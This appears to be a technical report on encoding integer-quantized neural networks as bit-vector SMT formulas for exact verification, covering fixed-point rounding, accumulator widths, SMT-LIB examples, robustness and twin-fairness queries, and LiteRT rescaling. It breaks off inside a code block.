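# Bit-vector and fixed-point SMT encodings of integer-quantized neural networks

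## Integer inference and the question a verifier answers

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by constants called weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear activation function to the result. Engineers usually train networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Before deploying one in a phone, car or sensor, they often convert it into a quantized network, whose weights and neuron values are integers of a few bits, commonly eight. The device then needs only integer arithmetic, which saves memory, time and energy. But every layer rounds its results and clips them to a range, so the device computes a slightly different function from the one the engineers trained.

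Formal verification of a network means proving that a stated property holds for every input in some set. Most verification tools treat the network as a function on real numbers and ignore its rounding. Bit-vector and fixed-point encodings instead express the network's integer arithmetic exactly, including rounding and clipping, as a logical formula. A general-purpose solver then decides the formula.

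Networks are quantized to save time and energy, and the savings are large. In *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers*, Novac, Boukli Hacene and colleagues (2021) timed a network for recognising human activity on a small STM32 board, using the chip maker's library. One inference (a single pass of an input through the network) took 1,387 milliseconds in floating-point arithmetic and 352 with 8-bit integers, which also used about a quarter of the energy. With the researchers' own conversion tool, accuracy on three datasets fell by roughly one percentage point at worst with 8 bits and held level with 16. But accuracy is an average, so it can stay level even when decisions on individual inputs change, and a verifier has to account for those changes.

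### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number uses a B-bit integer n to represent the value n/2^F, where F is the number of fractional bits. The hardware stores only n, while F is part of the format. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a signed format as the set of values n/2^F with −2^(B−1) ≤ n < 2^(B−1). Neighbouring values are 2^−F apart over the whole range, whereas floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero.

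*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the format B = 8, F = 3 as an illustration. In this format, 3.25 is stored as 3.25 × 2^3 = 26, which is 00011010 in binary. Signed hardware integers use two's complement, in which the top bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128 instead of +128. The bits 11100110 therefore mean −26, and the fixed-point value is −26/8 = −3.25. The format runs from −16 to 15.875 in steps of 0.125.

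Most real numbers fall between two steps, so the format needs a rounding rule. For example, −0.3 becomes −2.4 after multiplication by 8. Rounding down gives −3, while rounding towards zero and rounding to nearest both give −2. The format also needs an overflow rule for numbers beyond its range. The number 20 would require n = 160, but the largest 8-bit signed integer is 127. Saturation stores 127, the nearest end of the range, which represents 15.875. Wrap-around keeps the low eight bits of 160, which represent −96 in two's complement, so the stored value is −12. In the arithmetic defined by Alsmann and colleagues, every operation computes the exact result, rounds it, and then applies the overflow rule.

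Notation varies between papers. Novac and colleagues write Q7.9 for what this report calls B = 16 and F = 9, because they count the sign as one of the seven integer bits. Sena and colleagues write ⟨5,3⟩ for B = 8 and F = 3.

### What a layer computes

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the integer-only scheme adopted by TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running networks on small devices. A neuron multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products and a 32-bit bias in a 32-bit register, the accumulator. It then scales the total down to the layer's output format, saturates it to 8 bits and applies the activation function.

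A two-input neuron gives a numerical example of the steps. Let B = 8 and F = 4, so each stored integer n represents n/16.

1. *Multiply and add.* The weights are 1.5 and −0.6875, stored as 24 and −11. The inputs are 2.0625 and 1.25, stored as 33 and 20. The accumulator receives 24·33 − 11·20 = 572. A product of two numbers in sixteenths counts 256ths, so the accumulator has 2F = 8 fractional bits. A bias of 0.5 is therefore 128 in the accumulator, and the total is 700, which stands for 2.734375. Up to this point the arithmetic is exact.
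2. *Rescale.* Shifting 700 right by F = 4 bits divides it by 16. The exact quotient is 43.75, and the shift drops the fraction and leaves 43, which stands for 2.6875.
3. *Clip.* The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Its variant ReLU-N also caps the result at N. With N = 6 the cap is 6·16 = 96, and 43 passes through unchanged.

The accumulator must be wider than the operands, since even this small sum is several times the largest 8-bit integer. Novac and colleagues use a register twice the operand width, and Jacob and colleagues use 32 bits for 8-bit operands. Jacob and colleagues also allow scales that are not powers of two, for which rescaling is an integer multiplication followed by a shift that rounds to nearest. They observed that trained networks tend to use the full 8-bit output range, so that saturation does all the clipping and the activation function has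 no further effect.

If the accumulator never overflows, a layer loses information only in rescaling and clipping. The weights also lost some precision when engineers rounded them before deployment, but a verifier of the quantized network takes the stored integers as they are. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the technique used to produce those integers therefore makes no difference to the verification problem.

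### The question and its dual

A verification problem consists of a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The question is whether every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q:

for all x: P(x) ⟹ Q(f(x)).

Solvers are built to search for things, so tools put the question the other way round and look for an x and a y with

P(x) and y = f(x) and not Q(y).

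An input that meets this description is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) use exactly this pair of formulas in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, and the middle part, y = f(x), contains the integer arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) stress in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that the problem is incomplete until the arithmetic used to evaluate f is specified. The same weights define different functions over the reals, in 32-bit floating point and in 8-bit fixed point, and a property may hold for one and fail for another.

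Researchers most often check robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a sample changes the predicted class. They usually measure distance in the maximum norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. For a sample x and a radius ε, P(x′) is the condition that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. These are simple linear bounds, which Sena and colleagues give as the reason tool builders favor this norm. Q is the condition that the output neuron for the original class exceeds all the others. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) uses the true label instead of the predicted one, which is equivalent whenever the network classifies the sample correctly. With integers of a few bits, two output neurons can easily hold the same value, so Q must also specify whether a tie counts as a change of class.

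When inputs are integers, the neighbourhood of a sample is finite, so one could in principle try every member. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each pixel may change by up to two grey levels in either direction, there are up to 5^784 images to try.

P and Q can describe properties other than robustness. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. Giacobbe and colleagues compared the grades that a network predicts for two students who differ only in gender, using two copies of the network in one formula.

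A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. (Sena and colleagues instead use "sound" to mean that every reported violation is real.) Interval analysis uses the bounds on the inputs to compute a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value. It is fast and sound, but its bounds are often too loose to prove a true property. Searching by gradient descent finds many counterexamples quickly, but a failed search does not prove that none exist.

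Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the full-precision output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output of the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the host machine's floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results on these networks. Integer inference is easier to model in one respect, because an exact integer sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The encoding must still match the deployed network's rounding and overflow rules.

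### SMT solvers and bit-vectors

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a Boolean formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain statements about numbers, arrays or bit strings, with a background theory that determines what the symbols in those statements mean. For example, the formula "x > 5 and y ≥ 0 and x + y < 3" has no solution over the integers, but over unsigned 8-bit numbers a solver could return x = 255, y = 1, because 255 + 1 wraps around to 0. For the dual question above, a result of "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" proves that no counterexample exists. In practice, even a complete solver may run out of time or memory before it reaches either answer.

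A bit-vector is a logical variable that stands for a fixed-length string of bits. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines the operations on bit-vectors for SMT-LIB, the common input standard of SMT solvers. The same bits can be read as unsigned or signed, so 1001 is either 9 or −7. Addition and multiplication of m-bit vectors work modulo 2^m, as they do in a processor. For example, 0111 + 0001 = 1000, so 7 + 1 gives −8 when the bits are read as signed. Since 2023 the standard has also included predicates that are true exactly when an addition or multiplication overflows. A formula can therefore reproduce an overflow exactly, or be used to check whether one can occur. QF_BV is the standard logic for bit-vector formulas without quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). Solvers usually decide these formulas by bit-blasting, which translates every operation into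 Boolean logic. A fixed-point number is represented in this logic by the bit-vector of its integer n, and whoever writes the formula keeps track of F.

### One network, one input, different verdicts

Sena and colleagues show why the arithmetic matters with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂).

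The requirement is f ≥ 2.7, and the input is (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic the neurons yield 0.004 and 2.741. Their sum is 2.745, which meets the requirement.

Now suppose the device uses B = 10 and F = 6, so that every number is a multiple of 1/64. The weights are whole numbers and convert exactly. The inputs do not, since 0.749 · 64 = 47.936 and 0.498 · 64 = 31.872. A device that rounds down stores 47 and 31. The first accumulator holds 128·47 − 192·31 = 64 and rescales to 1. The second holds 64·47 + 256·31 = 10,944 and rescales to 171. The output is 172/64 = 2.6875, which violates the requirement. (Sena and colleagues print 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64 and must be an error.) A device that rounds its inputs to nearest stores 48 and 32 instead. The neurons then yield 0 and 176, the output is 2.75, and the requirement holds by a wider margin than in real arithmetic. The weights,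 bit widths and input are the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of the rounding rule.

| Arithmetic | x₁ | x₂ | f | f ≥ 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.749 | 0.498 | 2.745 | yes |
| F = 6, rounding down | 47/64 | 31/64 | 2.6875 | no |
| F = 6, rounding to nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 2.75 | yes |
| F = 7, rounding down | 95/128 | 63/128 | 2.71875 | yes |
| F = 1, rounding to nearest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | no |
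| F = 0, rounding to nearest | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |

Sena and colleagues also ask how coarse a quantization can become before a network's decisions go wrong. The lower rows of the table suggest that there is no simple threshold. With rounding down, adding a seventh fractional bit removes the violation. With rounding to nearest, the network passes with no fractional bits, fails with one, and passes again with six. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a network that similarly gains and loses robustness as the number of bits changes. They also found verdicts that differ between the real-valued and quantized versions of a classifier trained on handwritten digits.

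Converting the requirement to integers can introduce an error. The bound 2.7 corresponds to 172.8 sixty-fourths. If the person writing the property rounds this down to 172, the output of 172 satisfies it and the verifier does not report the violation. Sena and colleagues warn in a footnote that such constants need checking.

A single input is a very small verification problem. A robustness-like problem allows each coordinate of the stored input (47, 31) to move by at most one step of 1/64. This neighbourhood in the maximum norm has nine members, four of which give an output below 2.7, the lowest being 168/64 = 2.625 at (46, 30). A solver answering the dual question would need to return only one of these four. If the condition P allowed only the other five, a complete solver would have to establish that none of them is a counterexample.

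### From one-bit networks to C code

The first exact encodings were for binarized networks, the extreme case of quantization, in which weights and neuron values are +1 or −1. Multiplying two of these values means checking whether two bits agree, and summing the products means counting the agreements. The activation function then compares the count with a threshold. For example, a neuron with five inputs outputs +1 if at least three of them agree with their weights. These operations translate directly into Boolean logic, so a SAT solver is enough.

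Narodytska and colleagues published such an encoding in September 2017, the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network. For a binarized digit classifier with five fully connected layers, they could prove robustness or find an attack for up to 95 percent of the images they considered. A month later, Cheng and colleagues used a method from hardware verification. They turned the network and the forbidden behaviour into a circuit with a single output bit that is 1 exactly when the behaviour occurs, then used a SAT solver to check whether it can ever be 1. Neurons in one layer often share parts of their weight vectors, so the circuit can count those parts once for all of them. On a traffic-sign network with 2,352 input bits and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory, while the encoding with shared counts found risky inputs in under ten minutes. Even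 on a network half as wide, neither encoding could decide one property within the 90-minute limit. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the property's confidence threshold was close to the value at which the answer changes.

Binarized networks remained a special case because using a single bit per weight often reduces accuracy considerably. Networks with 4, 8 or 16 bits reintroduce multiplication, rescaling and rounding. Giacobbe and colleagues presented the first complete method for them in 2020. They encoded the whole network as one QF_BV formula and applied the method to a digit classifier with 890 neurons, at widths from 6 to 10 bits.

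Tools for verifying fixed-point programs already existed by 2020, but each defined the arithmetic in its own way, which made results hard to compare and solvers hard to reuse. In *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Baranowski, He and colleagues (2020) proposed a shared theory that makes fixed-point numbers, rounding modes and overflow modes part of the solver's input language, and they tried it on small quantized networks. To speed up verification, Henzinger and colleagues developed techniques that shrink the bit-vector formula before it reaches the solver.

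Sena and colleagues moved the starting point from the mathematical description of the network to its source code. They take the network as a C program and replace its arithmetic with fixed-point routines. They then run the model checker ESBMC, which builds an SMT formula from the code and checks whether any execution can violate a stated assertion. The approach is still in use, and *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) describes translating quantized graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, from PyTorch into C for ESBMC. It reports that the tool scales poorly as the C code accumulates arithmetic operations and loops.

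## Writing a layer as a bit-vector formula

Giacobbe and colleagues assemble y = f(x), the part of the query that contains the integer arithmetic, from small groups of equations. Each neuron outside the input layer contributes one group, and the formula joins all the groups with "and". Take a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₖ, weights w₁ to wₖ and bias b, all in their stored integer form. Its equations are:

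1. s = w₁·x₁ + … + wₖ·xₖ
2. t = b + ashr(s, F)
3. y = clip(t)

The variable s is the accumulator. In the second equation, ashr is the arithmetic right shift, which moves the bits F places to the right, drops the lowest F bits, and fills the top F with copies of the sign bit. This takes the accumulator from 2F fractional bits back to F, the same number as the bias. The third equation applies ReLU-N through two nested conditions. If t is negative, y is 0; if t is at least the stored cap 2^F·N, y is that cap; otherwise y is t. In the next layer, y is one of the inputs.

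A neuron with two inputs is enough to show every step. Let B = 8, F = 4 and N = 7, the settings of the 8-bit digit classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues verified. The weights 1.5 and −1.25 become 24 and −20, the bias 0.25 becomes 4, and the cap is 7·16 = 112. The inputs 0.5 and 0.6875 become 8 and 11. Then:

- s = 24·8 − 20·11 = −28
- t = 4 + ashr(−28, 4) = 4 − 2 = 2
- y = 2

The low eight bits of −28 are 11100100. Shifting them right by four places and copying the sign bit gives 11111110, which is −2. The output 2 stands for 0.125. In real arithmetic the neuron would output 0.140625, or 2.25 sixteenths, so the rounding error here is a quarter of a step. The inputs (88, 10) would give t = 123, which the last equation clips to 112.

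Once the inputs are fixed, each equation determines one more variable. The formula therefore has exactly one solution for each input, and that solution contains the values a device computing this way would produce. A formula with this property is a bit-exact encoding.

Convolutional layers need no new equations. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) describes a convolution as a linear layer in which some neurons share weights and every weight outside a local window is zero. Giacobbe and colleagues leave out terms whose weight is zero, so a neuron with a 3-by-3 window on a greyscale image has nine terms, regardless of the image's size.

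### Room for the sum

In the bit-vector theory of Barrett and colleagues, both operands of a multiplication must have the same width, and the result has that width too. Multiplying the 8-bit weight 24 by the 8-bit input 16 should give 384, but in eight bits the result wraps around to −128, and the shift then yields −8 instead of 24. The formula would overflow where the device, which has a wider accumulator, does not.

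A quick test can miss this mistake. With the inputs (8, 11), the first product wraps from 192 to −64 and the second from −220 to 36. Their sum is −28, the correct value, because errors that are multiples of 256 disappear whenever the true sum fits in eight bits.

Giacobbe and colleagues rule out overflow by choosing the width in advance. The product of two B-bit numbers fits into 2B bits. Adding k such products can make the result k times as large, so the variables get 2B + ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits. For the neuron above, this is 16 + 1 = 17. The seventeenth bit is necessary if weights and inputs can take any 8-bit value, since (−128)·(−128) + (−128)·(−128) = 32,768, and the largest signed 16-bit number is 32,767. In the first layer of an 8-bit digit classifier, each neuron adds 784 products, so this comes to 16 + 10 = 26 bits. Partial sums have fewer terms, so they also fit, whatever the order of the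 additions.

Henzinger and colleagues state the rule with one more bit, which gives 18 bits for this neuron. Either width is safe, but both are larger than necessary because, with the weights fixed at 24 and −20, the sum always fits into 14 bits. Henzinger and colleagues later used bounds of this kind to shrink the formula. Under the rule, the formula describes a device whose accumulator never overflows. Giacobbe and colleagues assume that common hardware behaves this way, and accumulators that do overflow need a different formula.

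The 8-bit inputs must be extended to the new width without changing their values. For signed numbers, sign extension does this by repeating the top bit. The number −11 is 11110101 in eight bits and 1111111111110101 in sixteen. Zero extension, which fills the new bits with zeros, would turn it into 245, but it is correct for unsigned values such as grey levels from 0 to 255. A formula for an image classifier may therefore need zero extension in the first layer and sign extension wherever a value can be negative.

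### The neuron in SMT-LIB

The three equations translate almost word for word into SMT-LIB code:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 8))    ; first input
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 8))    ; second input
(declare-const s  (_ BitVec 17))   ; accumulator
(declare-const t  (_ BitVec 17))   ; after shift and bias
(declare-const y  (_ BitVec 17))   ; output

; weighted sum
(assert (= s (bvadd
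  (bvmul (_ bv24 17) ((_ sign_extend 9) x1))
  (bvmul (bvneg (_ bv20 17)) ((_ sign_extend 9) x2)))))

; shift right by F = 4, then add the bias 4
(assert (= t (bvadd (bvashr s (_ bv4 17)) (_ bv4 17))))

; clip to the range from 0 to 112
(assert (= y
  (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 17)) (_ bv0 17)
  (ite (bvsge t (_ bv112 17)) (_ bv112 17)
       t))))
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator before its operands. The term `(_ bv24 17)` is the number 24 in 17 bits. This notation has no minus sign, so the code gets −20 by applying `bvneg` to 20. The term `((_ sign_extend 9) x1)` puts nine copies of the sign bit in front of the eight bits of x1. `ite` means if-then-else, and `bvslt` and `bvsge` are the signed comparisons "less than" and "greater than or equal".

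The choice between signed and unsigned comparison matters because the 17 bits of −2 represent 131,070 when read as unsigned. If the code compared t with 112 first and used an unsigned comparison, a slightly negative t would produce the maximum output instead of 0. The formula handles the negative case first, so only non-negative values reach the second test.

When the inputs are fixed, solving the formula computes the neuron's output. With `(assert (= x1 (_ bv8 8)))` and `(assert (= x2 (_ bv11 8)))`, the only solution has y = 2. An engineer can compare these outputs with those of the real device before trusting any proof. The test inputs should include some that make s negative, because different rounding rules can produce the same results whenever s is nonnegative.

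The formula for the whole network repeats this block with different constants. The digit classifier has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, so its formula contains 106 groups of three equations, with up to 52,544 products of a neuron value and a constant weight. How the formula groups the additions does not affect its solutions, but it has a large effect on solving time.

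Later users have rewritten the sum in other ways that leave its value unchanged. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses small quantized networks in proofs about hardware designs. Each network assigns a number to every state of a circuit, and the solver checks that this number decreases as the proof requires. The method uses the layer formula of Giacobbe and colleagues, which applies the same shift and adds the bias after it. The SMT solver Bitwuzla slowed down significantly on negative numbers, so the researchers summed the positive-weight and negative-weight terms separately and subtracted once at the end. The neuron above becomes 24·x₁ − 20·x₂, where both products are non-negative if the inputs are. They also replaced each multiplication with shifts and additions. Since 24 = 16 + 8, for instance, 24·x₁ is x₁ shifted left by four places plus x₁ shifted left by three.

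### Rounding down or towards zero

The shift rounded −1.75 down to −2. However, Giacobbe and colleagues describe this step as one that "rounds towards zero" and present the arithmetic shift as the practical way to do it. The shift gives a result one lower than rounding towards zero when the sum is negative and not a multiple of 2^F, and the same result otherwise. Rounding −1.75 towards zero gives −1, so t would be 3 and the neuron would output 3 instead of 2. Lechner, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, repeats the wording and the formula in the thesis.

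For a negative number, SMT-LIB defines `bvashr` as inverting all bits, shifting in zeros from the left and inverting the bits again. Shifting −28 right by 4 bits therefore gives 27, then 1, then −2. Signed division, `bvsdiv`, instead removes the minus sign, divides, drops the remainder and restores the sign. Dividing −28 by 16 gives 28, then 1, then −1. Replacing `(bvashr s (_ bv4 17))` by `(bvsdiv s (_ bv16 17))` models a device that rounds towards zero, and the rest of the code stays the same.

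The difference affects only some neurons. If s is negative and the bias is zero or negative, then t is at most 0 under both rules, and clipping makes the output 0. A positive bias can lift the results above zero, and the outputs can then differ. In the example, where the bias is 4, they differ for every s between −63 and −1 that is not a multiple of 16. They differ by only one step of 1/16, but always in the same direction, and the next layer multiplies the difference by its weights and sums the contributions of many neurons.

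### The place of the bias

Henzinger and colleagues add the bias to the accumulator before shifting, as TensorFlow Lite's integer scheme does. The bias must then have 2F fractional bits, like the accumulator, so 0.25 becomes 64 instead of 4. The inputs (8, 11) now give −28 + 64 = 36. Dividing by 16 gives 2.25, which both rules round to 2.

When the bias is added inside the accumulator and the result is later clipped at 0, it makes no difference whether the device rounds down or towards zero. If the sum including the bias is non-negative, the two rules are the same operation. If it is negative, both give a result of at most 0, which clipping turns into 0.

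For rounding down alone, the order is irrelevant as long as the bias in the accumulator is exactly 2^F times the bias b in the output format. The added multiple of 2^F passes through the shift unchanged:

⌊(s + 2^F·b) / 2^F⌋ = ⌊s / 2^F⌋ + b,

where ⌊ ⌋ denotes rounding down. The formula of Giacobbe and colleagues and that of Henzinger and colleagues then describe the same function. Only the combination of rounding towards zero with a late bias, which is what the 2020 text describes, gives a different output for (8, 11):

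| Rounding | Bias added | t for inputs (8, 11) | y for (8, 11) | t for inputs (8, 15) | y for (8, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | after the shift | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Down | before the shift | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Towards zero | after the shift | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Towards zero | before the shift | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The inputs (8, 15) give a weighted sum of −108. Adding the bias of 64 gives −44, or −2.75 sixteenths, which becomes −3 when rounded down and −2 when rounded towards zero. ReLU-N clips both results to 0, but engineers often leave the last layer of a classifier without an activation function. If another output neuron of such a layer holds −2, rounding towards zero produces a tie between the two classes, while rounding down puts the other neuron's class ahead.

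Adding the bias before the shift can also be more precise. A bias of 0.28 is 4.48 sixteenths, which the output format rounds to 4. At the accumulator's scale of 1/256, it is 71.68, which rounds to 72. For the inputs (4, 6), the weighted sum is −24. Adding 72 and then shifting gives 48/16 = 3, whereas shifting first gives −2 + 4 = 2. A verifier therefore needs to use the bias value the device stores and add it at the same point the device does.

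Henzinger and colleagues give each neuron its own shift distance, which lets the formats differ between layers. In general, the distance is the number of fractional bits in the inputs plus the number in the weights, minus the number in the output. The upper end of their clipping range is a power of two minus one, such as 127, instead of a multiple of 2^F, such as 112. Their text and formula also disagree on rounding, since the text describes rounding to the nearest representable value but the formula rounds down. For an accumulator of 44, which is 2.75 sixteenths, the nearest value is 3 but the formula gives 2, and clipping at 0 changes neither result.

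### Adding the property

The equations so far describe what the neuron computes. To complete the query, one adds the input condition P and the negation of the output condition Q. Suppose the first input stays at 8, the second may move by one step from 11 in either direction, and the output must not exceed 3:

```
(assert (= x1 (_ bv8 8)))
(assert (bvsle (_ bv10 8) x2))
(assert (bvsle x2 (_ bv12 8)))
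(assert (bvsgt y (_ bv3 17)))      ; the negated property
(check-sat)
```

For x2 = 10, 11 and 12, the neuron outputs 3, 2 and 1. None exceeds 3, so the solver returns "unsat" and the property holds. If signed division replaces the shift, the outputs are 4, 3 and 1, and the solver returns "sat" with x2 = 10 as the counterexample. Someone who built a device to match the description "rounds towards zero" but verified it with the published formula would therefore prove a property that the device violates.

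For robustness of the digit classifier, P contains an upper and a lower bound for each of the 784 pixels. Giacobbe and colleagues allowed changes of one grey level for the first 200 test images and two for the next 100. The bounds can wrap around. With a change of one grey level, a background pixel of value 0 has an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0 − 1, which is 255 in eight unsigned bits. No pixel can satisfy both, so P would have no solution, the solver would return "unsat", and every image with a black pixel would appear robust. The program that writes the formula must therefore clamp the bounds to the range 0 to 255 before inserting them. Checking that P alone is satisfiable exposes this kind of mistake.

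Giacobbe and colleagues encode Q as the condition that no output exceeds the output of the original class. Its negation is a disjunction over the outputs, true if any of them is larger. A tie therefore counts as robust. If the outputs for 3 and 9 are equal on a picture of a 9, the solver reports no attack, but a program that picks the first of the largest outputs would classify the picture as a 3. The formula clips the output neurons like all the others, so in the 6-bit network, where F is 2, each output has only 29 possible values, from 0 to 28. Replacing "larger" with "larger or equal" in the query would make every tie count as an attack.

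### Two copies of one network

Giacobbe and colleagues define the query for several networks at once. P may relate the inputs of different networks, and Q may compare their outputs. If two of the networks are copies with identical weights but separate variables, the query can express properties of pairs of inputs, such as that changing one attribute never changes the output by more than a given amount.

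In the neuron above, let x₁ be a yes-or-no attribute with the stored values 0 and 16, which stand for 0 and 1. The second copy has inputs u1 and u2, output v, and its own three equations with the same constants. The query asks whether the attribute can ever change the output by more than 23 steps:

```
(assert (= x1 (_ bv0 8)))          ; attribute absent
(assert (= u1 (_ bv16 8)))         ; attribute present
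(assert (= x2 u2))                 ; all else equal
(assert (bvsgt (bvsub v y) (_ bv23 17)))
(check-sat)
```

The answer is "sat". With x2 = 0, the copies output 4 and 28, a difference of 24. Changing 23 to 24 in the query makes the answer "unsat", because the attribute contributes 24·16/16 = 24 steps and clipping can only reduce the difference. The largest possible effect is therefore 24 steps, or 1.5.

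Giacobbe and colleagues used this construction to measure gender bias in a network that predicts mathematics scores between 0 and 100. The data described 1,000 students by gender, parents' education, lunch plan and attendance of a preparation course. Lechner adds that the data set is synthetic and that 900 students were used for training and 100 for testing. The average score was 63.63 for girls and 68.73 for boys, so a network could learn a gender difference from the data. The network had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the researchers trained it for 7-bit quantization.

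The researchers called two students twins if all their features except gender agree. The property holds if the predicted scores of twins differ by at most β points, so a counterexample is a pair of twins whose scores differ by more than β. The researchers raised β step by step until the formula became unsatisfiable, which gave the tightest bound. If the property holds for one β, it also holds for every larger one, so binary search would find the same bound, with at most seven queries for whole numbers from 0 to 100.

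| Total bits B | Mean test error (percent) | Tightest bound on the gap between twins (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The bound fell from 22 points at 6 bits to 15 at 10 bits. (Giacobbe and colleagues give the range as 15 to 21 in their text, but their table shows 22.) But the test error was lowest at 7 bits, the width used in training, and highest at 10. Lechner reports standard deviations of about 3.4 for the individual errors. With 100 test students, each mean is therefore uncertain by roughly 0.3. The differences between the means are too small to interpret, so test error alone gives no reason to prefer 10 bits to 6.

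The bounds have no sampling error, because each covers every pair of twins the formula allows. But they describe the worst pair, and the average gap may be much smaller. They also come from a single trained network. Giacobbe and colleagues give no bound for its real-valued version, so the table doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap existed before quantization. The researchers concluded in 2020 that quantization "plays a role" in determining the bias, and Lechner wrote two years later that it "can play a role".

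The condition that Giacobbe and colleagues print requires the twins to agree on every feature except gender but does not limit the features to codes that occur in the data. If the full query had no such limits, the worst pair could have a lunch plan or a level of education that does not exist, and the true gap between real students could be smaller than the bound. With these limits, the few multiple-choice features would allow so few different students that a short program could run the network on every pair and find the same maximum. A solver becomes necessary when the features that twins share have too many possible combinations to try, as the pixels of an image do.

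## Rounding, saturation and overflow in deployed integer code

The layer formula of Giacobbe and colleagues scales by a power of two and rounds down, whereas TensorFlow Lite (which Google now calls LiteRT) scales by arbitrary factors and rounds to nearest. In LiteRT, the last digit of a result can also depend on which routine does the rescaling.

### Scales and zero points

Jacob and colleagues let an integer q stand for the real number

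r = S·(q − Z).

The scale S is any positive real number, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents 0. A fixed-point number with F fractional bits is the special case S = 2^−F and Z = 0. A zero point lets a layer use all 256 values of an 8-bit integer for the range it covers. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, so setting Z = −128 assigns all 256 values to non-negative numbers. Zero is also represented exactly, which is necessary in convolutional layers because they often pad image borders with zeros.

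The 2017 scheme uses one scale and one zero point for a whole array of weights. Jacob and colleagues found that this can fail when the weights of one output channel (the neurons that share one window of weights) span a range over 100 times wider than those of another, because the smaller weights lose most of their precision. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* therefore allows a separate scale for each channel. It also fixes the weights' zero point at 0 and limits the weights to between −127 and 127, while neuron values may use the full range from −128 to 127.

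A zero point is easy to encode. Take the neuron with stored weights 24 and −20 and a bias of 64 in the accumulator, and give its inputs the scale 1/16 and the zero point −128. The inputs 0.5 and 0.6875, previously stored as 8 and 11, become −120 and −117. With q1 and q2 as 8-bit variables and a as a 32-bit accumulator, the weighted sum is:

```
(assert (= a (bvadd (_ bv64 32) (bvadd
  (bvmul (_ bv24 32)
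    (bvadd ((_ sign_extend 24) q1) (_ bv128 32)))
  (bvmul (bvneg (_ bv20 32))
    (bvadd ((_ sign_extend 24) q2) (_ bv128 32)))))))
```

Adding 128 subtracts the zero point of −128. The accumulator receives 24·8 − 20·11 + 64 = 36, the same value as before. Since the weights are constants, the program that writes the formula can also multiply out the brackets:

24·(q₁ + 128) − 20·(q₂ + 128) + 64 = 24·q₁ − 20·q₂ + 576.

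The input zero point is now part of the bias, so it adds no work for the solver. Jacob and colleagues use a similar expansion to save work on the device. Their weights can also have a zero point, which requires the device to compute an extra sum over the inputs. An SMT formula doesn't need that sum, because the encoder can subtract the weight zero point from each constant weight in advance.

### Rescaling by a multiplier and a shift

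The accumulator counts in units of the input scale times the weight scale, and the output counts in units of its own scale. The output integer is therefore

q_out = Z_out + M·a, where M = S_in·S_weight / S_out,

rounded to an integer. Jacob and colleagues write M as 2^−n·M₀, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1, and store M₀ as the integer nearest to 2^31·M₀. The device multiplies the accumulator by this integer and shifts the product right by 31 + n places.

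Suppose the output scale of the example neuron is 0.01. Then M = (1/256)/0.01 = 0.390625 = 2^−1·0.78125, so n = 1 and the stored multiplier is 0.78125·2^31 = 1,677,721,600. This conversion is exact, but most scales leave a small error, so the formula must contain the stored integer and not the ratio of the scales.

A right shift rounds down. Adding half the divisor beforehand turns this into rounding to nearest. For a shift by 32 places, half the divisor is 2^31:

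```
(assert (= p (bvmul ((_ sign_extend 32) a)
                    (_ bv1677721600 64))))
(assert (= r ((_ extract 31 0)
  (bvashr (bvadd p (_ bv2147483648 64)) (_ bv32 64)))))
```

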